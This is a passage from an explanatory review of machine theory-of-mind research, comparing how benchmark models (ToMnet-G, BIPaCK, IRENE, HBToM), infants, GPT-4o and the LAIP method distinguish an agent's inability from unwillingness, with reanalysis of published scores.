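| ToMnet-G, trial type left out | 75 | 66 | 69 | 48 | 65 |
| BIPaCK, trial type left out | 98 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
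| ToMnet-G, scenario left out | 71 | 65 | 73 | 75 | 71 |
| BIPaCK, scenario left out | 98 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 94 |

ToMnet-G's scores on particular types of trial suggest that it is not as good as a person, although with full training it looks about as good. In some goal-preference trials, the test video puts a harder obstacle in front of the object the agent likes less, so a model can pass by predicting that the agent will take the easier route. ToMnet-G got all of these right, which *AGENT* attributes to this cue. When both routes were equally hard and only the agent's preference could decide, it got 57% or 67% right, depending on the type of trial.

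The same cue probably explains ToMnet-G's 75% on cost-reward trials after training on the other three scenarios. That figure is the average of 95% on trials with a harder obstacle in front of the less-liked object and 55% on trials with equal obstacles. The equal-obstacle trials do test whether the model learned anything from the agent's refusals, and on these it was close to guessing. A model that treated giving up at the highest wall as dislike of A would also score about 50% on them, but so would one that ignored the familiarisation videos.

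ToMnet-G also failed on a more basic test, a type of action-efficiency trial in which the surprising ending shows the agent passing through a solid wall. When trained without this type of trial, ToMnet-G gave the impossible path the lower surprise score in 95% of pairs. A model that doesn't account for walls stopping an agent has no basis for telling a blocked agent from a reluctant one.

BIPaCK's scores hardly changed when trials were missing from its training, because it starts with most of what it needs: a physics engine, a planner and the assumption that agents weigh rewards against costs. This gives it a large advantage, but doesn't mean the researchers fitted it to the answers. BIPaCK used a different physics engine from the one behind the animations and reduced every obstacle to a box, and the animated agents followed hand-written movement rules instead of its planner. It did worst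 with small walls, where it sometimes overestimated the cost of jumping and wrongly predicted that the agent would walk around. Across trial types, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.55, compared with 0.06 for ToMnet-G.

For the unobserved-constraints trials, the researchers removed the screen from the data, filled in the hidden part of the path with a fitted curve, and had the models judge whether that path suited the scene. Neither model had to guess what was behind the screen, whereas the infants in the original experiments saw only the jump and the screen. The scores therefore measure whether a model expects efficient movement, which the action-efficiency trials already test. In the main results, both models also received the exact positions of everything, so these scores don't measure how well either would handle raw video.

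### When barriers surround the favourite

BIB's agents are flat shapes moving through mazes seen from above. Its central test for distinguishing "can't" from "won't" begins with eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent chooses one object over another as both move around the maze. The test phase has two versions. In the first, black barriers surround the preferred object, and the agent goes to the other object. In the second, the agent goes to the other object even though both are within reach. A model passes if its surprise score is higher in the second version.

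Only the second choice in this matched pair is free, but a model can pass without any information about what the agent likes. Suppose a model predicts only that agents go to objects they can reach, and treats all reachable objects as equally likely choices. When both objects are accessible, it gives the agent's actual choice a probability of 0.5. When barriers surround one object, it gives the choice of the other a probability of 1. The free choice is therefore more surprising under the model, so it gets every pair right.

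To rule this out, we need the same model's score on BIB's preference task, a maze version of Woodward's experiment. The table gives both scores, along with those for two related tasks. In the multi-agent task, a model must not assume that a newcomer shares the first agent's favourite. In the blocking-barrier task, an agent goes to a key, which is sensible if a removable barrier blocks its path to the goal and odd if the barrier isn't in the way.

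| Percentage of pairs ranked correctly | Preference | Multi-agent | Unreachable favourite | Blocking barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | 26.3 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 47.1 |
| BC-RNN | 48.3 | 48.2 | 81.6 | 56.8 |
| Video-RNN | 47.6 | 50.3 | 74.0 | 62.9 |
| Video transformer | 80.8 | 49.2 | 85.5 | 64.2 |
| IRENE | 48.5 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 83.5 |
| HBToM | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The first three are Gandhi and colleagues' networks, all inspired by ToMnet. The two BC networks predict the agent's next move, and Video-RNN predicts the next frame of the video. All three trained on up to 28,000 episodes of simpler tasks, such as an agent walking to a single object or choosing between two objects right beside it. The tests required them to combine what they had learned from these tasks separately.

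All three models did fairly well when the favourite was unreachable but failed on preference, as expected if they relied on the shortcut. In about 70% of preference trials, BC-RNN and Video-RNN predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. BC-MLP scored well below chance because it had learned where the agent usually went, so it predicted that the agent would return to the same spot even when the objects had switched positions.

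If a model has learned which object the agent likes, failing a pair in the unreachable-favourite task could mean that it treats a blocked choice as a changed preference, since it is no less surprised when barriers force the agent's choice. The first three networks had shown no sign of having learned the preference, so their errors need another explanation. Gandhi and colleagues found that Video-RNN failed to account for the barriers and frequently predicted that the agent would head for the enclosed object.

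The network most likely to have mistaken a forced choice for a change of mind is the video transformer that Hein and Diepold (2022) applied to BIB in *Comparing Intuitions About Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*. It scored above 80% on both tasks, so it may well have learned preferences, and this mistake could explain some of the 14.5% of unreachable-favourite pairs that it failed. The published scores aren't enough to confirm this, and Hein and Diepold report that the transformer tended to exploit peculiarities of the training data.

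### A better network, or a better shortcut

*Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) tried to fix these weaknesses with a network called IRENE. The network received each frame as a graph, with links for spatial relations such as which objects are next to each other or to one side. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, summarised the familiarisation trials. IRENE scored higher on the unreachable favourite than any earlier neural network, though it beat the video transformer by only 0.3 points.

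It was also at chance on preference. A network that can't identify which object the agent prefers can't be inferring that the agent would have preferred the one behind the barriers. Bortoletto and colleagues also retrained IRENE on subsets of the training tasks, and one result makes the shortcut still more plausible. After training only on episodes with a single object, IRENE still got about 78% of the unreachable-favourite pairs right. Agents never choose between objects in those episodes, but a network could learn from them that agents walk to objects and that barriers stop them, which is all the shortcut requires.

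The results on barriers are more encouraging, but mixed. IRENE scored 83.5% on the blocking-barrier task, well above the transformer's 64.2%. A shortcut is harder to find here because the agent goes to the key in both versions, which can be told apart only by the barrier's position or presence. BIB also has a control in which a barrier stands in the maze without obstructing anything, like a locked door unrelated to Ruth's honey. The agent should ignore the key and go straight to its goal, but IRENE's predictions were at chance (52.4%). Its score on this control rose to 92.7% when Bortoletto and colleagues left out the training task in which an agent uses a key to let itself out. The fully trained network had seen agents fetch the key whenever there was a barrier, so it may have learned to associate barriers with keys without learning when a barrier is in the way.

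Bortoletto and colleagues argue that IRENE relies less on heuristics than its predecessors. Its score on the multi-agent test supports this, because earlier networks all scored at chance. In that test, a familiar agent and a newcomer both take the object that the familiar agent used to avoid, and the model should treat only the familiar agent's choice as surprising. It is odd, though, that a network can distinguish the agents' preferences but fail to predict what one agent prefers. When Bortoletto and colleagues limited the graph to links between neighbouring objects, the multi-agent score rose to 98.2%, while the unreachable-favourite score fell to 41.1%. If both scores depended on a single understanding of what agents want and can do, we would expect them to rise and fall together.

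IRENE's developers also wanted to test it on AGENT, but no code for the models was available, and rebuilding them from the published description proved extremely difficult. As far as they knew, nobody else had published results on AGENT by then, so no outside group had checked the comparison between ToMnet-G and BIPaCK.

### What the infants did

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested whether babies can do BIB's tasks. They showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom while a caretaker sat with eyes closed. In the main experiment, 58 infants completed 288 sessions. The infants looked longer when an agent abandoned its usual object for the one now in that object's place, and when an efficient agent took a needless detour.

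The 47 infants tested on the unreachable favourite showed no significant difference between the forced choice and the free one (p = 0.891). This doesn't prove that babies lack the idea. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the new barriers alone may have surprised the infants, or that the infants took the changed maze for a different place and had no expectations about what the agent would want there. Other researchers have found that 16-month-olds expect a person to reach for a toy in an open container rather than an identical one under a lid. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues found the distinction in nine-month-olds, though those infants were dealing with a live person who was keeping a toy from them.

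The infants tested showed no preference between the two endings, so a high score on this task isn't evidence that a model matches infants. This is hard to reconcile with Bortoletto and colleagues' claim that IRENE's expectations agree with infants' when the favourite is unreachable. Overall, a dummy model that gave everything a surprise score of zero matched the infants more closely than any of the three ToMnet-style networks. Its average error was 0.143, against 0.297 for the best network. Video-RNN had higher surprise scores for the free choice, but Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to the same shortcut, because the network had failed the tasks that require knowing an agent's goal.

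### A planner that removes the unreachable option

The only model in the table with high scores throughout is HBToM, which Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built by hand. It keeps two estimates for each agent. The first, θ, is the probability that the agent will choose each object. The second, β, measures how efficiently it moves once it has chosen:

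P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the negative of the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. This is the noisy rationality rule from the naïve utility calculus, with β in place of 1/κ. Because HBToM infers β from each agent's behaviour, it can attribute an inefficient route to poor planning without changing its estimate of the agent's preference. HBToM scored 96.6% and Video-RNN scored 50.1% on pairs in which the same inefficient route is surprising from a previously efficient agent but not from one that has always been inefficient.

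To handle cases where the agent can't reach its preferred object, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that the agent knows which objects are out of reach. Their model removes those objects from the list of options and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the model starts with equal expectations for objects A and B, and counts the familiarisation trials as eight clear choices of A, the probability that the agent will choose A again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.90. The probability of B is therefore 0.10 when both are accessible, but 1 when barriers surround A. Unlike the shortcut, this calculation uses the agent's preference, and the model's score of 99.7% on the preference task confirms that it can infer that preference.

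The scores may be slightly inflated because of how HBToM was tuned. HBToM combines three measures of surprise: how far its estimate of the goal moves, how far its estimate of efficiency moves, and how badly it predicts what the agent does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the weights using 220 artificial episodes that resembled the test set and included implausible endings, which BIB's own training data lack. Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with HBToM for this reason. But the weighting has only six adjustable numbers, far too few to teach a model about agents. The tuning may have added a few points, but it can't plausibly account for the gap between chance and 99.7%.

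HBToM's more serious limitation is that it treats ability as all or nothing. An object is either reachable or not, and distance affects the agent's route but not its choice among reachable objects. If an agent passed up its favourite because it lay at the far end of the maze, HBToM would lower its estimate of how much the agent liked that object. The deletion step prevents this mistake only when barriers close the favourite off completely. BIB contains no trials that would reveal the mistake. AGENT's cost-reward trials would, and BIPaCK handles those well because it weighs rewards against costs when predicting where an agent will go. Both planners' scores reflect real inference, but each planner makes the kind of inference that its own benchmark tests.

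BIB also stops one trial too early. It measures a model's surprise at the forced choice, but not how that choice affects the model's later predictions. As with Ruth's locked door, a choice the agent couldn't avoid is no evidence of what it likes, so the probability of A in an open maze should stay at 0.90. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they hoped to demonstrate this in a later version. A model that counted the forced choice as an ordinary choice of B would lower its estimate only to 9/11, or 0.82, and so would still predict A. Eight forced choices in a row would expose the error. If the barriers were then removed, a sound model would still put the probability of A at 0.90, while one that mistook inability for unwillingness would put it at 9/18, or 0.50.

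## Whether a language model's predictions and explanations agree

Inverse planners such as HBToM use the same equations to infer what an agent wants and to predict what it will do, so their predictions and explanations must agree. A language model has no built-in link between the two, so a user can ask one what Ruth will do about the honey, ask in a new conversation why she left it, and get two sensible but unrelated answers.

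In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Muchovej and colleagues find it reasonable to expect theory of mind in any agent that can socialise at a human level. But they doubt that this holds for language models, which might give good answers about people without any general model of how minds produce behaviour. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o against three criteria that they think any real theory of mind must meet.

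Coherence means that a system combines costs, beliefs and desires systematically when it predicts an action. Abstractness means that it combines them the same way when surface details change, such as when the obstacle is a wait instead of a walk. Consistency means that its explanations fit its own predictions. A system can meet the last two criteria and still be wrong about people. For example, if it expected everyone to choose the fruit they dislike, it would be consistent as long as it also concluded that someone who chose an apple dislikes apples.

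### Fruit across the room and films after a wait

In the first of two test worlds, ContainerWorld, John stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket stands in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. John can't see inside them, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He may like both fruits or only one.

This makes nine combinations of actual contents, nine of beliefs and three of desires, or 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 cases. Muchovej and colleagues wrote each case as a short text and asked GPT-4o which container the character would open. They took its answer from the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket" as the next word.

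In the second world, MovieWorld, Alex is at a foreign film festival and speaks too little of the language to ask about the programme. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and since each lasts two hours, he can't see both in full. Action and romance replace apples and oranges, and a film can mix the two. Every case in ContainerWorld has a counterpart in MovieWorld, where the drawback is waiting instead of walking.

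### One case in both directions

Suppose John believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples. Let a fruit he likes be worth 3 to him, a fruit he dislikes 0, and the walk cost 1. With κ = 1, the noisy rationality rule gives these forward predictions:

| John's desires | Utility of box | Utility of basket | Probability that he goes to the basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes only apples | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
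| Likes only oranges | 3 | −1 | 0.02 |
| Likes both | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |

An observer explains an action by reading the last column as likelihoods. If the three sets of desires are equally probable beforehand, the probability that John likes apples starts at 0.67. It rises to 0.98 if he walks to the basket and falls to 0.46 if he takes an orange from the box. If the basket were as close as the box, taking the orange would lower the probability to 0.36, because the walk would no longer help explain why he passed up the apples.

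John's unclaimed apples are like Ruth's honey, except that he could certainly get them, because no basket in ContainerWorld is locked and every character has the skill to open one. ContainerWorld therefore tests whether a system accounts for the effort an action takes, which is only part of telling inability from unwillingness.

### How well GPT-4o predicted actions

To test coherence, Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of six simple rule-based models. One, HumanToM, uses beliefs, desires and costs. The other five each leave out one or two of these. The Cost model, for example, always chooses the nearer option. GPT-4o's predictions matched HumanToM's most often in both worlds. An earlier draft of the paper reports 87% agreement in ContainerWorld and 60% in MovieWorld, compared with 74% and 45% for Cost.

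The 87% is only slightly better than the 85% agreement with HumanToM that a system would get by always answering "box". HumanToM predicts that John will cross the room only when he thinks the box holds nothing but the fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something he likes, which happens in 36 of the 243 cases.

The draft's percentages, however, allow a better test. Cost always answers "box", so 74% agreement with it means that GPT-4o chose the basket in 63 cases. Its agreement with HumanToM is 87%, so those 63 must include 34 of the 36 cases in which HumanToM chooses the basket. GPT-4o therefore found nearly all the cases where John's walk across the room was worthwhile, whereas always answering "box" would miss them. It also chose the basket in 29 cases where HumanToM would not.

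The same arithmetic shows that GPT-4o's disagreements with HumanToM in MovieWorld all went in one direction. GPT-4o chose the later film for Alex in 133 cases, including all 36 in which HumanToM did. In the other 97, HumanToM chose the earlier film.

### From distance to time

Agreement with HumanToM measures how human-like a model's predictions are. Muchovej and colleagues also tested abstractness without comparing answers to HumanToM, by checking whether GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers in the other. For action predictions the correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean the answers rose and fell together perfectly.

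They then asked GPT-4o to infer John's mental states from his action. Some questions also gave his beliefs and asked for his desires, some gave his desires and asked for his beliefs, and some gave neither and asked for both. All of them stated what the containers actually held. The correlation between worlds was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.39 for beliefs and desires together, and 0.18 for desires.

The weak result for desires matters most for Ruth's case. GPT-4o's desire inferences in one world account for only about 3% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). If it had a general idea of inconvenience, it would count both a long walk and a long wait as reasons for passing up something one likes. An assistant that allowed for distance but not for time might learn correctly that its user likes a shop across town, yet conclude that she dislikes a restaurant when she skips its two-hour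 queue.

The correlation of 0.18 means that good desire inferences in one setting would be poor evidence of good ones in another. It doesn't show that GPT-4o makes this particular mistake, since many patterns of error could produce the same figure.

The 0.78 for beliefs may not reflect an abstract theory either. Each question stated what the containers held, so GPT-4o could often have answered by assuming that John believed the truth. That assumption carries over easily from fruit to films and requires no reasoning about his action. The text provides no similar default for his desires.

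### Two checks for consistency

GPT-4o might still have had a separate but sound theory for each world, so Muchovej and colleagues compared its explanations with its predictions within each world.

The Bayesian check uses GPT-4o's own predictions as the likelihoods, in place of the last column in the table above, to calculate what GPT-4o should infer from each action. It then correlates these results with what GPT-4o inferred when asked directly. The more lenient validity check feeds the inferred beliefs or desires back into the prediction question. For example, suppose GPT-4o explains John's walk to the basket by saying he likes apples. It passes if, when told that John likes apples, it predicts that he will walk to the basket.

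The workshop version of the study, in the proceedings edited by Alon and colleagues, reports the Bayesian correlations for MovieWorld and no positive correlation in ContainerWorld. The validity scores come from the earlier draft.

| GPT-4o's inferences | Correlation between worlds | Bayesian check, MovieWorld | Validity check, ContainerWorld | Validity check, MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.03 | 78% | 81% |
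| Desires | 0.18 | 0.57 | 58% | 83% |
| Both together | 0.39 | 0.13 | 56% | 89% |

The validity scores need a baseline, which is easiest to work out for the joint inferences. Each of the nine combinations of contents came with two questions, one in which John went to the box and one in which he went to the basket. A system that ignored his action would give the same explanation both times, and that explanation would lead to the right action in only one of the two, for a score of 9 out of 18. GPT-4o scored 10 in ContainerWorld and 16 in MovieWorld. The baseline for the other two kinds of inference is unclear because, judging by the percentages, Muchovej and colleagues seem to have left out some cases, and they don't say which in the draft.

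Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated. This conclusion fits the ContainerWorld results reasonably well but is too strong for MovieWorld, where desire inferences correlated at 0.57 with the Bayesian calculation and the joint inferences nearly always implied the right action. The workshop version describes the MovieWorld validity scores as striking agreement, while the 2026 paper counts them as a failure because they fall short of 100%.

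GPT-4o was thus less consistent in the world where its predictions looked more human. This supports the view that its predictions and explanations don't come from one theory. It also shows why accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model can explain a refusal. GPT-4o correctly predicted when John would cross the room for apples, but what it inferred from his crossing or staying put didn't follow from those predictions.

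The Bayesian check also has a weakness. Its formula in the earliest draft, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), has no term for the prior probability of each belief or desire, so in effect it treats them all as equally probable. An observer who reasonably assumes that people usually know what a box contains and usually like fruit could use one causal model throughout and still fail the check. An assumption that beliefs are usually true would explain both the 0.03 for beliefs in MovieWorld and the 0.78 between worlds. The validity check is less sensitive to priors, so the 10 out of 18 in ContainerWorld is the more damaging result.

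Researchers can also connect predictions to explanations by using a language model's estimates of how an agent would act to calculate what the agent wants, as in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*.

### Whether the two worlds are equivalent

The abstractness result depends on the two worlds posing the same problem. A 90-minute wait differs from a 50-step walk, although either could put Alex off. He can have dinner during the wait, and with only five minutes to go he might prefer not to rush. Muchovej and colleagues suggest that the switch from effort to time caused the drop in agreement with HumanToM. HumanToM is also a set of rules, and the paper reports no human answers that would show whether people treat the walk and the wait alike.

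The mixed options create a bigger difference. Someone who dislikes oranges can take just an apple from a box that holds both, but someone who dislikes romance has to sit through it to watch an action-romance. It may therefore make sense for him to wait for a pure action film, whereas walking to a basket of only apples would be pointless. A sound reasoner should predict different actions in the two worlds and infer different desires from those actions.

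The questions may have differed too. In the earliest draft, the ContainerWorld question is which container John *would* take fruit from, while the MovieWorld question is which screening Alex *should* go to. The MovieWorld wording calls for advice rather than a prediction, and a good adviser would use the true genres, which are in the prompt but unknown to Alex. Muchovej and colleagues later reworded the ContainerWorld question, so they may have changed the MovieWorld question as well.

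These two differences could explain much of GPT-4o's apparent bias toward the later film. Suppose an adviser recommends that film whenever it would suit Alex better, judging by either his beliefs or the true genres. Suppose the adviser also considers a mixed film best for someone who likes both genres and second best for someone who likes only one. This adviser would recommend the later film in 122 of the 243 cases, close to GPT-4o's 133. Similar totals don't prove that the cases are the same, but Muchovej and colleagues have made their data public, so others could rescore just the cases without mixed options, where the worlds match more closely. If desire inferences still correlated at about 0.18 there, the evidence against an abstract theory would be much stronger.

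Reading answers from next-word probabilities causes smaller problems. GPT-4o had to fill in a fixed form without reasoning first, so the test measured only its immediate answers. The method also overestimates the probability of words that the model produces in more than one piece, such as "dislikes" ("dis" and "likes"), as noted in the earliest draft. This particularly affects the desire questions, but the distortion is probably slight because "likes" and "dislikes" were the only permitted answers and hardly any other word beginning with "dis" would have competed.

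### Newer models

In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues tested one version of one model, released that May. They expect other language models to perform similarly, because such models have trouble recovering causal structure from statistical patterns, but they leave the question open. The study appeared as a conference abstract in 2025 and as a full paper in 2026. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on another model or a formal reply.

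The closest evidence comes from tests of reasoning models, language models trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave several of them false-belief tests, stories involving sarcasm and double bluffs, and newly written variations on simple tasks. The reasoning models handled changes in wording better than other models did. De Haan and colleagues think these models had become more reliable at finding the right solution without acquiring a new kind of reasoning about minds.

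*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports less favourable results. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than their non-reasoning counterparts, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lower when made to reason for longer. On HiToM, a test of beliefs about other people's beliefs, DeepSeek-R1 did much better when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o's fixed form also offered a short list of permitted answers, so the format might explain part of the model's inconsistency.

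Robustness to wording could help a reasoning model give matching predictions and explanations in ContainerWorld and MovieWorld. It wouldn't guarantee consistency, because a model can answer every version of a prediction question correctly and still use a different method to explain actions. Neither of these papers compares a model's inferences with its own predictions.

Repeating the original test on newer models would require a different method. The original works only with models whose next-word probabilities are available, which ruled out Claude 3.5 at the time. With a reasoning model, the probability of the final word would also depend on whichever chain of thought the model wrote first. Researchers could instead ask each question many times and count the answers. Each world requires only 477 questions: 243 for actions, 162 for desires, 54 for beliefs and 18 for desires and beliefs together.

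## Stories in which the preferred option is blocked

In ContainerWorld and MovieWorld, people can always have the option they prefer. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham wrote stories in which that option may be unavailable. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, they tested whether language models account for this and introduced LAIP, a system that derives its explanations from its own predictions.

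### A diner who turns back

Bob is looking for lunch. His route leads past a Chinese restaurant, then a Mexican one, then a Japanese one. Restaurants are almost always open, but he can't be sure that one is until he sees it. He can see from the start that the Chinese restaurant is open, and he sees that the Mexican one is open too before he walks past the Chinese one. When he reaches the Mexican restaurant, he can finally see the Japanese one. He turns round, goes back and eats Chinese food.

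The story has two versions. Bob takes the same route in both, but the Japanese restaurant is closed in one and open in the other.

If the Japanese restaurant is closed, Bob's route makes sense for someone who likes Japanese food best, Chinese second and Mexican least. He passed an open Chinese restaurant because he hoped for something better, which can't have been Mexican food because he could have had that on the spot. Once he saw that the Japanese restaurant was closed, he went back for his second choice. If the Japanese restaurant is open, no ranking explains what he did. Someone who liked Japanese food best would have kept going, someone who liked Mexican best would have gone into the Mexican restaurant, and someone who liked Chinese best wouldn't have walked past the Chinese one. He may have changed his mind or been choosing at random.

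Most of the information comes from Bob turning back. Gelpí and colleagues compare the language models with an ideal observer, a Bayesian calculation which assumes that a diner makes a random move 1% of the time. Outside the Mexican restaurant, Bob can go on, go in or go back. Suppose a random move is equally likely to be any of the three. If Bob ranks Japanese first and Mexican last, the probability that he turns back is about 0.99 when the Japanese restaurant is closed and 0.003 when it is open. If he always chooses at random, he turns back a third of the time in both versions. An observer who initially considered these two explanations equally probable would, after seeing Bob turn back, assign the Japanese-first ranking a probability of 0.75 in the closed version and 0.01 in the open one.

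### How LAIP gets from predictions to explanations

LAIP, short for LLM-augmented inverse planning, splits this reasoning between a language model and ordinary arithmetic:

1. The language model lists hypotheses about what the agent likes and gives each one a prior probability.
2. For each hypothesis in turn, the model considers what the agent can see and estimates how probable each available action would be if that hypothesis were true.
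3. The agent acts. A program outside the model then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.
4. These results become the priors for the agent's next move.

The language model therefore only makes forward predictions, and the arithmetic converts them into explanations. This guarantees the consistency that GPT-4o lacked in Muchovej and colleagues' tests, but the answer can still be wrong. If the model mispredicts what people who love Japanese food do, it will also misjudge who loves it.

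For Bob's story, GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, from strict rankings to choosing at random. Gelpí and colleagues compared LAIP with four other ways of using GPT-4o and gave every method the same list, with each hypothesis starting at 5% in the main analysis. In the zero-shot prompt they asked only for the probabilities, and in the chain-of-thought prompt they also asked the model to reason first. The other two, ReAct and Reflexion, are established methods that have a model reason in repeated rounds or review its earlier answers. The second column of the table gives the combined probability of three hypotheses that fit the open version: that Bob chooses at random, that he picks Chinese or Japanese depending on his plans after lunch, and that he isn't fussy and takes whatever is convenient.

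| Method | Japanese first, then Chinese, then Mexican (restaurant closed) | No firm ranking (restaurant open) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 15% |
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Zero-shot prompt | 1.2% | 12.6% |

In the closed version, three of the methods finished below 5%, so watching Bob moved them away from the right answer. ReAct and Reflexion became more confident that he preferred Chinese food, apparently because he ended up eating it. The models' instructions had explicitly mentioned that people can't eat at a closed restaurant even if they like the food.

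The difference between the two versions is more informative than either probability alone. LAIP gave the Japanese-first ranking a probability of 48.4% when the restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. The zero-shot prompt gave 1.2% and 1.9%, a tiny difference in the wrong direction. LAIP's estimates also changed most when Bob turned back, as they should have.

LAIP's 48.4% for the correct answer is less of a weakness than it may seem, because the hypotheses overlap. A man who picks Chinese or Japanese depending on his plans could also have taken the closed route, so a sound reasoner would leave some probability on that explanation. The more serious weakness is that each figure comes from only ten runs on each version of one story.

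### Ten routes and seven models

A second study tested seven language models on ten combinations of routes and closures, running each combination five times. Some of the combinations form further matched pairs. In two of them, for example, Bob goes straight to the Chinese restaurant after seeing whether the Mexican one is open. If it is open, Mexican food can't be his favourite, but if it is closed, his favourite might be Mexican or Chinese. A model that had learned to treat whatever is closed as the favourite would choose Mexican food in the second case, when it should be unsure. Gelpí and colleagues report averages over the routes instead of results for each pair, so it isn't clear how often the models made this mistake.

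The table gives the correlation between each method's probabilities and the ideal observer's over all ten routes. In the second column, the model received the likelihoods and had to apply Bayes' rule itself. In the third, it carried out all of LAIP's steps in a single answer.

| Language model | LAIP | LAIP, model does the arithmetic | LAIP's steps in one prompt | Chain of thought | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
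| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

Doing the arithmetic made no real difference to GPT-4o, but it ruined the results of GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2. These weaker models made useful predictions about what Bob would do and then couldn't combine them. (Gemma 2 has no scores in the last three columns because it didn't provide the probabilities.)

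GPT-4o had a different problem. It could apply Bayes' rule when given the likelihoods, and it could estimate them well when asked about one hypothesis at a time. Yet it scored only 0.22 when asked directly what Bob liked, and asking it to think step by step barely helped. Its score rose to 0.80 when a single prompt spelled out LAIP's steps. So it had the abilities the task needs, but without those instructions it didn't work out what Bob would have done if he liked Japanese food best. Muchovej and colleagues found a similar gap in ContainerWorld.

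Gelpí and colleagues collected no human answers for these routes. Their argument that LAIP's results resemble human judgements rests on an earlier Bayesian model that closely matched people's judgements on a similar task with food trucks. The prompt in their appendix numbers the rooms differently from the routes they list. If the language models were given this mismatched numbering, it could have lowered the scores of the simpler prompts, though GPT-4o scored 0.94, which shows that it could follow the layout.

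All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Reasoning models might set out the alternatives unprompted, which would shrink LAIP's advantage over a plain question. Running Bob's story on a current model would be easy, but no results from such a test have been found.

### Alice's four lunches

Bob has only a few possible moves, and the models have the full list. Gelpí and colleagues also tried a more open-ended story, in which Carol has to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's surprise party. Carol doesn't know what Alice likes, so she watches what Alice eats on four occasions: in the food court at work, which has pizza, sushi, burgers and so on; downtown, which has food from all over the world; in a very small town with only fast food, coffee and doughnuts; and when Alice is ill and needs something plain.

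A second language model, Gemma 2, played Alice, whose favourites included Thai and Indian food. She ate a favourite only one time out of four, when she chose Thai food. The other three times, she couldn't because of where she was or because of her stomach.

GPT-4o, in the role of Carol, started with 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes. After the four lunches, LAIP gave a combined probability of 0.371 to the hypotheses that Alice loves Thai food and that she loves Indian food. The zero-shot prompt gave those two hypotheses 0.047 and gave 0.622 to three that Gelpí and colleagues describe as a taste for plain or comfort food. If Carol relied on the zero-shot answer, she might choose plain or comfort food for Alice's birthday.

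The individual probabilities in the paper's appendix complicate this result. They add up to 0.374 for LAIP and 0.026 for the zero-shot prompt, so the second figure doesn't match the main text. The 0.622 also includes 0.251 for the hypothesis that Alice is budget-conscious and prefers cheap, filling meals. Without it, the probability of a taste for comfort food or simple home cooking is 0.371. Being budget-conscious isn't really a taste in food, and this hypothesis doesn't separate liking cheap food from being short of money.

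Half of LAIP's score comes from Indian food, which Alice never ate. LAIP gave Indian food 0.185, almost as much as the 0.189 it gave Thai food, and gave Mexican food 0.145. One Thai lunch is no evidence that Alice loves Indian food, let alone Mexican. It is fairer to compare the scores for Thai food alone, and LAIP's 0.189 is still about eight times the zero-shot prompt's 0.023.

There is also some doubt about why LAIP was so cautious. GPT-4o imagined six things Alice might do at each lunch, but what she actually did could be worded differently from all of them. LAIP therefore measured how similar her action was to each imagined one and converted the similarities S into weights:

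wᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / (exp(S₁) + … + exp(S₆))

Suppose one imagined action matches Alice's perfectly, with a similarity of 1, while the other five have a similarity of 0.5. The formula gives the perfect match a weight of 0.25 and each of the others 0.15, so three quarters of the weight goes to actions she didn't take. If LAIP applied the formula as published, it would have drawn only weak conclusions from any lunch, whether or not Alice had a choice.

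Without a matched version of the story, we can't tell whether a system understands why Alice ate toast or is slow to learn anything from what she eats. In that version, Alice would eat the same plain meals while healthy and surrounded by Thai and Indian restaurants, and a sound observer would conclude that she likes plain food. Gelpí and colleagues also don't report how many times they ran this story, so the figures may come from a single run.

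### Obstacles that belong to the person

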